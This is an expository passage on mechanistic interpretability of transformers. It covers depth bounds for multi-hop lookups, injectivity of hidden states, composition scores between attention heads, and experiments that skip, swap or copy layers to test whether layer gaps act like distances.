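### How many layers a chain of lookups needs

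Depth has a more definite meaning for tasks that need several lookups in a row. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study *k-hop induction*. To make one hop, you find the previous occurrence of the last token and move to the token after it, which is what the induction circuit does. A second hop repeats this from where you landed. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", one hop leads to "b" and two hops lead to "c".

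A transformer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It doesn't need a separate round of attention for each hop because it processes all positions in parallel. Once each position holds the address of the place two hops away, a head can attend to that place and copy the two-hop address held there, which gives the address four hops away. The next layer gives eight. Sanford and colleagues trained small models with two to six layers and found the same pattern. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16.

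Sanford and colleagues show that the depth needed grows at least in proportion to log k, provided that the number of heads times the width of the model is well below k and that a conjecture from distributed computing holds. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to tell one loop of N points from two loops of half the size. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) derives limits on depth using a more complicated task, in which each step applies a function to two arguments. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) discusses a depth bound for a task of this kind and describes the corresponding question for plain k-hop reasoning as apparently still open.

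This result supports measuring distance on the state graph rather than the component graph. The components that could take part in a 16-hop lookup are all adjacent or nearly adjacent in the component graph, yet the best known construction needs six successive layers. The token gap again makes no difference, since a hop across 900 tokens takes no more layers than a hop across nine. By contrast, a recurrent network needs at least k layers for k hops, or a state whose width grows in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text.

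### Why a deterministic network loses nothing

The state graph looks like a workable basis for both theorems, except that a transformer reading a text is deterministic. The states one layer down determine the value of any state above the embeddings, so the resampling in the Lightcone Theorem returns the same value. Resampling could change an embedding only if a different word would have produced exactly the same states above it.

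*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the final state at the last position. If a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, no two different prompts lead to the same state. *Injective* means that different inputs always give different outputs.

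The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function h of the model's weights. The usual building blocks of a transformer are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, one only needs a single choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings. If they first differ earlier, one can set a head to attend to that position and copy its content.

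Random starting weights therefore fall outside the thin set with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't turn a region of possible weights that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't lead into the set either. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the conclusion holds for all pairs of them at once. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

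Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. Then they took the ten prompts whose states were closest, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the text from the states at one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state at that position. On GPT-2 small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

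This makes the Telephone Theorem trivial. The mutual information between the text and the stream equals the entropy of the text at every layer, so it never falls, and the quantity that survives is the text itself. The Lightcone Theorem also becomes trivial, because resampling changes nothing and the "earlier state" is the present one.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately. If the last position's state at a layer determines the whole text, it also determines every other state, so the others are trivially independent given that state. Under exact information theory, a single position is therefore a Markov blanket, just as the whole sequence is, although the wiring diagram alone doesn't make it one. Every property of the text, from its topic to its 37th letter, would also be redundant across all the layers at that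 position.

Information that survives far away must mean more than injectivity. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out that the injectivity results leave open how the recoverable signal relates to the directions the model uses for prediction. To draw a meaningful conclusion from the theorems, we need a way to disregard information that is present but makes no practical difference.

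### Noise, rounding and limited readers

One remedy is to add noise, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues did for simpler networks with the same problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Earlier studies had reported that layers lose information about their input during training. Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true mutual information in those deterministic networks was either infinite or constant. The earlier studies had rounded each neuron's output into bins, and had instead measured how tightly the network clustered similar inputs.

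Goldfeld and colleagues instead added random noise to every hidden neuron while the network was running. Two states that differ by much less than the noise then become almost impossible to tell apart, so information can be lost between layers. A little noise did little harm to a classifier for handwritten digits, which made 50 errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but it made 2,200 at a level of 0.5.

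Adding noise would restore the Telephone Theorem across layers, with the layer gap as the distance. But the result would depend on the chosen noise level and on where the noise is added. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pair of last-token states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Adding the same noise to a separate copy of each layer's states would therefore tend to make later layers appear to contain more information about the text than earlier ones. Adding noise inside the network as it runs avoids this, because the noise from each layer carries over into the layers after it. The information would also be hard to measure, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 768 at each position.

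The injectivity theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers round theirs and lose information, so the theorem can't hold exactly in practice. Specifying 1,024 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16,000 bits, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold only 12,288, so some prompts must share a final state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, since real text is much more predictable and needs far fewer bits.

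At the precisions where these models normally work, rounding removes very little information. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also became harder to separate as contexts grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, so the states could still differ by small amounts.

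A third approach counts only the information that a limited reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of permitted prediction methods. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information from X to Y is then

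I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it can be much smaller. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

Usable information suits transformers because each neuron or head reads only a small part of the stream. In the induction example, the state at the final "b" may determine the whole text long before the induction head acts. But the head's output makes "c" easy to read there, so the usable information about "c" should rise.

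That rise is also a problem because the Telephone Theorem depends on processing being unable to create information, and Xu and colleagues show that processing can create usable information, as decryption does. Usable information isn't symmetric either. If a function is hard to reverse, a limited reader can learn more about the output from the input than about the input from the output. The proof that a mediator determines any redundant summary relies on symmetry when it moves from what X_1 reveals about the summary to what the summary reveals about X_1. That step needs a new justification for usable information.

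*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the patterns that a computationally limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. Its example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is close to the idea behind natural abstractions. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of objects that emerge and how they move.

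But Finzi and colleagues also stress that this kind of information depends on the observer, so the same data can look structured to one and random to another. If usable information replaces mutual information, different minds will need similar limits as well as similar surroundings to reach the same abstractions. Adding noise avoids this dependence and keeps the theorems, but the trained model doesn't supply the noise level.

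## What the weights show about shared subspaces

The wiring diagram treats the residual stream at each position as a single object. In GPT-2 small, the stream at each position is a vector with 768 dimensions, and each component reads from and writes to only some of the directions in it. Two components can therefore be adjacent in the diagram and still pass almost no information between them, because one writes to directions the other doesn't read. The trained weights determine how much their directions overlap, so the overlap can be measured without running the model.

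### Virtual weights and limited bandwidth

Suppose one component writes through a matrix W and a later one reads through a matrix R. Whatever the earlier component produces reaches the later one multiplied by RW. Elhage and colleagues call this product *virtual weights*, because it works like a direct connection however many layers separate the two components. For two neurons it is a single number, the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If RW is zero, the later component receives nothing directly from the earlier one.

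Components can't all use separate directions, because the stream is too narrow. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the twelve heads of a single layer could fill it. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and so do the neurons in later layers that will read from it. A 768-dimensional space can hold far more than 768 directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, an arrangement known as *superposition*. But each component then also reads a little of what the others wrote.

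Some components may free up space in the residual stream by deleting content. Elhage and colleagues found neurons that subtract what they detect, because their write direction is almost opposite to their read direction. Some heads attend mostly to their own position and seem to write back the negative of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues treated these findings as hints of deletion, and noted that such components might delete content only in certain contexts. Virtual weights don't account for deletion, so RW can be large even if a component in between has cancelled the write.

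### The coupling coefficient and its chance level

Doubling a component's weights doubles RW without changing which directions the component uses. The coupling coefficient C removes this effect by dividing the size of RW by the sizes of R and W. Elhage and colleagues introduced it as the *composition score* for pairs of heads, and Wang extended it to neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. Each pair of heads gets three scores because the later head can read through its keys, queries or values.

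A stream with only two dimensions, east and north, shows how C works. If one neuron writes due east, C is cos 60°, or 0.5, for a neuron that reads along a direction 60° away from east, and zero for one that reads due north. If the writer is instead a head that puts 90% of its squared weight on east and 10% on north, C² is 0.9 for a neuron that reads east and 0.1 for one that reads north. For a reader that weights both directions equally, C² is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it would be 0.5 however the head divided its weight.

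The general formula is

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl,

where p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction, q_l is the writer's share on its l-th direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two.

The chance level for C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to one. A randomly oriented direction is equally likely to align with any of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so it has the same mean whatever the weights. The chance level is 0.5 in two dimensions and 1/768 when d = 768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

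The maximum value of C depends on how many directions each component uses. C reaches 1 only when each side uses a single direction, as neurons do. Two heads whose 64 directions coincide and carry equal weight have C² = 1/64, so C is 0.125. A reader and a writer that both used all 768 directions equally would score exactly at chance. C therefore measures how selectively two components share directions, and using 1 − C as a distance would not put even perfectly matched heads at zero.

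### A map of every connection

Wang computed C for every pair in which the first component can affect the second, in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, a model family with public checkpoints from training. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs, and the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 134 billion pairs. To judge each score, Wang calculated how much C² would vary if one component's directions were rotated at random.

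Averaged over keys, queries and values, 70–89% of head pairs in each model lie more than two standard deviations from chance. Many are coupled more strongly than chance, and many others, which Wang calls *avoidant*, are coupled more weakly. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs are above chance for keys and 34% are below. For values, 25% are above and 65% are below. Limited bandwidth might explain the avoidance, since heads that carry unrelated content interfere less if they use different directions, but Wang leaves the question open.

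These percentages show that the alignments are not accidental, but they don't measure how large the alignments are. For one pair that Wang examined closely, head 4.7 writing to head 8.10, a coupling of zero would lie 36 standard deviations below chance, and the trained pair lies 15.7 above chance. This gives a C of about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for chance and about 0.037 for the cutoff of two standard deviations. Avoidance is also partial. The median avoidant pair for keys in GPT-2 small is 8 standard deviations below chance, which for a pair like this one would leave more than three quarters of the chance-level C². Avoidance therefore weakens edges in the component graph but does not remove them, which would require a coupling of exactly zero.

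All of this structure comes from training. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs lie beyond two standard deviations on either side, about what chance predicts, so every head is roughly equally close to every later one. Strong coupling develops before most of the avoidance. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of pairs in Pythia-160m were above chance for keys and 73% for queries, and practically none were below. The share of pairs showing avoidance for values rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order, with avoidance for values rising from 0% to 9% and then to 50%.

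Most pairs of neurons have a C close to what chance predicts, but a small minority have a much higher one. Of the 623 million possible pairs in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have a C of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14, and 2,066 reach 0.5. The remaining pairs share the residual stream, but neither neuron has any special access to the other.

### Do distant heads connect more often?

Nearly half of all scores for connections between heads in GPT-2 small exceed chance by two standard deviations, so Wang used a stricter test to find the most notable ones. The 1,051 connections that passed link 717 pairs of heads. The linked pairs have a median layer gap of five, compared with four for all eligible pairs, and the share of pairs with a link roughly doubles when the gap is large.

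| Layer gap | Eligible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3,024 | 190 | 6.3% |
| 3–4 | 2,448 | 142 | 5.8% |
| 5–6 | 1,872 | 128 | 6.8% |
| 7–8 | 1,296 | 151 | 11.7% |
| 9–11 | 864 | 106 | 12.3% |

Wang reads this as evidence of long-range communication, but the selection method limits what it can show. Wang compares each score only with scores of the same type at the same layer gap, subtracting the median C for that gap and dividing by a measure of the spread, because nearby components share more of the stream's general geometry. Suppose the typical C were 0.060 at a gap of one, with a spread of 0.005, and 0.035 at a gap of nine, with a spread of 0.003. A distant pair at 0.050 would score 5 and a neighbouring pair at 0.065 would score 1, so the method would select the distant pair even though its connection is weaker.

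The procedure thus removes any tendency for typical coupling to fall with the layer gap, so the table can't show whether typical coupling weakens with distance. It does show that at gaps of seven or more, a larger share of pairs stand out from others at the same gap. This may be due more to particular layers than to distance. A pair can be seven or more layers apart only if the writer is in layers 0 to 4, and at a gap of eleven every writer is in layer 0. Layers 0 and 1 mostly contain heads whose output many later heads read.

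When coupling between heads is compared with chance but not standardised by layer gap, it varies in ways that the gap alone does not predict. Heads in layers 2 to 6 couple mainly to the next one to three layers. Heads in layer 0 couple less than expected by chance to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. Heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to couple to one another less than expected by chance.

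*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ranks head pairs in GPT-2 small by raw composition score. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were still in widely separated layers, such as layers 1 and 11 for values. Wang's standardisation alone therefore does not explain the long-range links, though they do depend on the choice of C.

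Yamagiwa and colleagues propose an alternative, the *projection kernel*, which ignores how strongly a head uses each of its 64 directions. It finds the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the best-aligned pair perpendicular to those, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles between them. Identical subspaces score 64, and random ones average 64²/768, or about 5.3. The projection kernel gives less prominence to links between distant layers and more to known circuits in the later layers. They tested how well each measure picked out 36 heads with known roles in the Mary and John task. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. They caution that the composition score may capture relationships that this one task doesn't involve.

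Across all pairs of heads, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. So although both measures are sensible and use the same weights, they give largely different rankings of the closest pairs.

### Removing a community

Wang also divided the linked heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, groups with more links inside them than expected from the number of links each head has. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. Standardising by layer gap probably makes such wide spans more likely, because it selects outliers at every gap, including long ones. But an ablation of one community shows that the communities are not just an artefact of the method.

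This community has 30 heads, including all five main induction heads. When Wang froze all of them, as in the earlier test of head 4.11, GPT-2 small lost 94.7% of the benefit it gets from copying repeated tokens. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% of that benefit.

The other 25 heads in the community also matter. Freezing them removes 72.9% of the benefit, compared with 60.8% for freezing only the five induction heads. These figures add up to well over 100%, so the two groups' effects are not independent. Freezing the 24 heads that remain after also excluding the previous-token head 4.11 removes only 13.5%. Wang attributes this to redundancy, with some heads able to compensate for the loss of others. The map grouped these heads using the weights alone, but Wang chose to freeze this community because it contained the known induction heads,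 and did not test the other four communities.

The evidence from other models varies in strength. In GPT-2 medium, freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4% of the benefit, compared with 2.0% for random sets. In Pythia-2.8B the figure was 97.1%, but the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A random set matched by layer had to include 222 of the community's heads and did nearly as much damage, while a set of the same size drawn from outside the community removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed 64–97%, so the comparison provides little evidence about its community.

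In a second experiment, Wang looked for directions that many components share. Wang added up each direction's coupling with all the heads, embeddings and unembedding, took the ten most widely used directions, and picked the two most closely tied to token position. Deleting these two dimensions at every layer removed 92.3% of the copying benefit in GPT-2 small and 82–96% across six models, while deleting two random dimensions had almost no effect. Heads in many layers therefore depend on the same narrow part of the stream, which supports the idea of a common medium more than private channels.

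Deleting these directions raised the prediction loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B, so it would be too strong to call them specific to copying. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the larger model had lost most of its ability to predict text.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

A composition score for whole heads can hide a strong connection along a single direction. *Talking Heads* found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. It therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

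The connections then became much clearer. In the Mary and John task, *inhibition heads* steer later *mover heads* away from copying the repeated name. One of the 64 pieces of inhibition head 8.6 couples to the queries of mover head 9.9 with a strength five standard deviations above the average of the rest. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connects through two of its pieces to the values of inhibition heads four or more layers later. Removing the strongest piece of an inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, so at least some of these connections matter when the model runs.

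*Talking Heads* found no such outlier between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, even though 4.11 ranks first for the keys of 5.5 in Wang's map. The two findings can both be true if that connection is spread over many directions. This seems plausible because the signal from 4.11 has to identify which of 50,000 tokens came before, while the inhibition signal only has to indicate the first name or the second.

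Two heads can thus be close along one direction and unconnected along the other 63. A claim about a feature depends on which components read and write that feature's direction, and one number per pair of components doesn't show this.

### Why coupling is not a distance

C measures coupling in one direction, from an earlier component to a later one, by comparing what the first writes with what the second reads. Swapping their roles would compare different matrices and describe an influence that cannot occur within a single pass through the model.

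The measure also violates the triangle inequality, as the earlier example of three neurons showed. The first neuron can still affect the third through the second, so counting indirect routes might fix this. Each link would have a length of −log C, which is zero for a perfect coupling and grows as the coupling weakens, and the distance from one component to another would be the length of the shortest chain of links. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality by construction, but it still applies in only one direction.

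But strong links between successive components don't guarantee that information passes along the whole chain. Suppose that A and C are neurons, and that B is a head between them with two channels of equal strength. One channel maps direction u to v and the other maps s to t, where all four directions are perpendicular. A writes along u, and C reads along t. The couplings from A to B and from B to C are both 0.71, yet nothing A writes can reach C through B. Detecting this requires multiplying the matrices along the whole chain, as in the path expansion for attention-only models.

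A shortest-chain distance would therefore sometimes be small even when neither the direct connection between two components nor the chain carries anything. It could still help in choosing which chains to check. But the independences that the Lightcone Theorem derives from graph distance would not follow from it, because a long route in this sense is only weak and could still carry some influence.

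### Which changes of basis leave the model the same

Coupling depends on angles, which depend on the coordinates used to describe the stream. Rotating those coordinates does not change C. If each writer's matrix W becomes QW and each reader's matrix R becomes RQᵀ, where Q is a rotation, the product RW and the norms of the matrices stay the same.

Stretching the stream, by contrast, can change C even when the reader receives exactly the same input. Suppose one neuron writes equally along east and north, and another reads only east, so C is 0.71. Now multiply the stream's east coordinate by ten and divide the reader's sensitivity to it by ten. The reader receives what it did before, but the writer now points almost due east, and C rises to 0.995. Dividing the coordinate by ten and multiplying the sensitivity by ten instead lowers C to 0.10. As Yamagiwa and colleagues note, any invertible change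 of this kind leaves RW the same but generally changes the composition score. Only a score of exactly zero is certain to stay the same. For an idealised class of networks that allows all such changes, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two equivalent networks may have no stream coordinates in common.

Normalisation makes real transformers less flexible. Many use *RMSNorm*, which divides the stream vector by its length, up to a constant, before a component reads it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the stream of such a model without changing its output. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. To build the rotation into the weights, one multiplies the embedding and every write matrix by it, and undoes it in every read matrix and the unembedding. The same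 rotation has to apply in all layers because the stream carries every earlier write forward. This is also why it makes sense to compare a direction written in layer 1 with one read in layer 11.

A stretch changes some lengths more than others, so it doesn't commute with normalisation, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains. It would therefore generally change the model's output. With RMSNorm, ordinary length, and with it ordinary angles, affects the computation. A write in any direction lengthens or shortens the vector, which weakens or strengthens every other signal after normalisation, even if no component reads that direction.

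GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates from each one and so treats one direction differently from the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which converts the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. Training can also give particular coordinates unusual statistics. Guda recounts that earlier work traced this effect mostly to the Adam optimiser. The effect would change a distance based on individual coordinates, but not C.

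After the final normalisation, the restriction disappears. Only the unembedding remains, and it is linear, so any invertible linear change to the stream leaves the predictions the same if the unembedding changes to match. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states this as a theorem. The *causal inner product* of Park and colleagues uses this freedom. An inner product is a rule that defines lengths and angles, and theirs makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an invertible matrix A that maps an unembedding vector γ, after subtracting a constant vector, to Aγ and the model's final vector λ to A⁻ᵀλ. The dot product of the two transformed vectors gives the same next-token probabilities as before. According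 to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the causal inner product was meant to unify reading a concept out of a model and steering the model by adding the concept's direction.

This is a reasonable choice for features that directly affect the next word, but it doesn't necessarily work for earlier layers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) applied the final unembedding to a middle layer, and the resulting predictions had an acceptance rate of at most 1.4%. Fitting the best rotation first raised this to only 5–10%. A middle layer can also hold content that is meant for later components and that the unembedding barely reads. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a large change along a direction holding such content hardly affects the output, even if the model uses that direction internally.

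So anyone who calls two features far apart in the stream has to specify the inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the claim that models represent concepts as directions, which it treats as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The theorem about natural latents partly avoids the problem. Stretching or rotating each part separately doesn't change the mutual information between two parts, so mediation and redundancy can be defined without angles. They still depend on how the stream is divided into parts, and a change of basis that mixes the parts can create or destroy redundancy, as in the two-particle example.

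### Channels and traffic

Even with the inner product settled, the weights show only which channels are available. An attention head may have the right directions to pass on a signal but never attend to the position that holds it. Its outputs may also occupy only a few of the 64 dimensions its weights allow. The scaling factor in normalisation varies with the text, so the strength of a chain of connections does too.

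Some evidence suggests that strong channels tend to carry signals. On ordinary text, the activity of neuron pairs with a C of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, since both could be responding to the same words.

Wang also ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of the copying benefit. Freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while freezing random sets matched by layer removed 0.1%. The highly ranked neurons do contribute to copying, but each contributes very little, even those with the strongest coupling.

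## What experiments on running models show about layers and attention paths

Researchers find out which of the available channels a model uses by running it on a text, interfering with one part of the model and recording what changes elsewhere. They have tested two of the four candidate distances this way, the layer gap and attention paths, and neither behaves much like physical distance.

### Skipping a layer

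If the layer gap works as a distance, removing a layer should disturb the next few layers more than those far above. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how far such disturbances reach, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 80 layers. They used ten school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K and proceeded as follows:

1. Run a prompt and record the residual stream h_l at the entrance to every layer l.
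2. Run it again, but skip layer s by passing its input on unchanged. Record the new stream h′_l.
3. For each later layer l, compare what it added to the stream in the two runs: ‖(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (h′_{l+1} − h′_l)‖ / ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖.

If a layer normally adds the vector (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the change has length 3 and the original vector has length 5, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all positions and prompts, because a layer might depend on another's output only occasionally.

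Skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late layers were about as important for the prediction as the early ones. The late layers seem to adjust the next-token probabilities without building on one another, although they are all adjacent in the component graph.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a random position in the text and measured effects only after that position. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few at the top. The information that later tokens get from earlier ones therefore comes mostly from the first half.

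Neither version isolates direct connections, because a change can pass through every layer in between. A third version subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread. This revealed scattered pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one, and Csordás and colleagues note that the paired layers need not be close together. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applied both skipping and subtraction to Qwen and Llama models and found the strongest dependence away from the outermost layers.

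Qwen 3 32B departs furthest from what a distance between layers would predict. Its early layers hardly use what other early layers computed at earlier tokens. Around layer 40, the model starts to combine information across tokens, and from there all the earlier layers matter. So for effects between tokens, layer 5 matters more to layer 40 than to layer 6.

### Neighbours that undo each other's work

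Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add at the same token. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, but in five of seven model families the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. The vectors from layers two or more apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

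Adjacent layers therefore have a different kind of relationship from layers two apart. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model and develops during pretraining. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have it, so the way layers are connected doesn't necessarily produce it.

A negative cosine could arise because both layers respond to the same text. To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution anywhere from zero to double before the second layer read it. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to that contribution. They also calculated how the second layer would respond to a small change along each of the fifty directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, which accounted for at least 15% of the variance of its output. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels a write completely,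 and around +0.5, which strengthens it by half. In pairs of layers without the effect, the responses clustered around zero.

This is much more direct evidence that components delete content from the stream than the hints Elhage and colleagues had. It also means that a write can last for the rest of the network or for a single layer, depending on its direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation. The number of corrections also varies with the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers, and the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6.

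Some measurements show that links between attention heads weaken slightly with layer distance. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how well a linear formula can predict one head's activity from that of others. The average strength of these links was 0.29 between heads up to two layers apart and 0.26 between heads further apart. Such a link does not necessarily mean that one head influences the other.

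### Equal gaps at different depths

Layers are an uneven unit of distance in a transformer, since some change the output much more than others. Early evidence came from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which found that deleting any single layer barely affected predictions unless it was the first. Veit and colleagues had found the first layer exceptionally important in image models too.

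Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted individual layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The exceptions were changes involving the first layer and, in Pythia, swapping the last two layers, which greatly reduced accuracy. In the middle of a model, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some operations give much the same result in either order. For those layers, the causal order is less strict than the layer numbers imply.

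In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in reverse order, in random order, and in parallel on the same input with their outputs averaged. Performance declined gradually in most cases, and random order did less damage than reverse order. Performance fell most on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and running the layers in parallel failed badly on GSM8K. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did more damage than any of these changes. The middle layers evidently share a representation but perform different computations on it.

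*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that swapping single layers had little effect on a standard model, but that accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks grew. Swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle reduced accuracy to chance. This is some of the better evidence for treating the gap between layers as a rough distance, at least within the middle of a network.

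The ends of the network differ from the middle. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied the weights of one layer into the place of another for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The change in the model's predictions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.036 nats for layers 4 and 5, 0.043 for layers 4 and 7, and 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. Copying between adjacent layers at the bottom of the network therefore changed the predictions about 60 times as much as copying between layers three apart further up.

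The damage from copying one layer over another could serve as a distance in place of layer count, but it usually depends on which of the two is overwritten, so Garcia had to use the larger value. Which layer appears safest to delete also depends on the test. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 ranked safest by a common measure of how similar the layers' activations are, but deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Layer 17 ranked safest by the damage from exchanging pairs of layers, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

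### Equal gaps in models of different size

Comparing two models requires deciding which of their layers correspond. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. A low prediction error meant that the larger model's state was a nearly linear function of the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that a gap of seven layers in the small model corresponds to a gap of twelve in the large one. The evidence comes from a single pair of related models, because the maps took 80 GPU-days to train.

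Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked where models of different sizes switch from building up features to refining a prediction. One criterion was the layer at which outputs, on average, stop opposing the existing stream and start reinforcing it. Two others used the *logit lens*, which applies the final unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The table gives the results, as a share of total depth, for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding.

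| Model | Layers | Outputs start to reinforce the stream | Divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | Top five tokens start to match the final five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, though they report a mild rise for the logit lens. In most rows, the choice of criterion matters more than model size. They also acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. For example, one 1.5B model apparently switched at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on competition maths.

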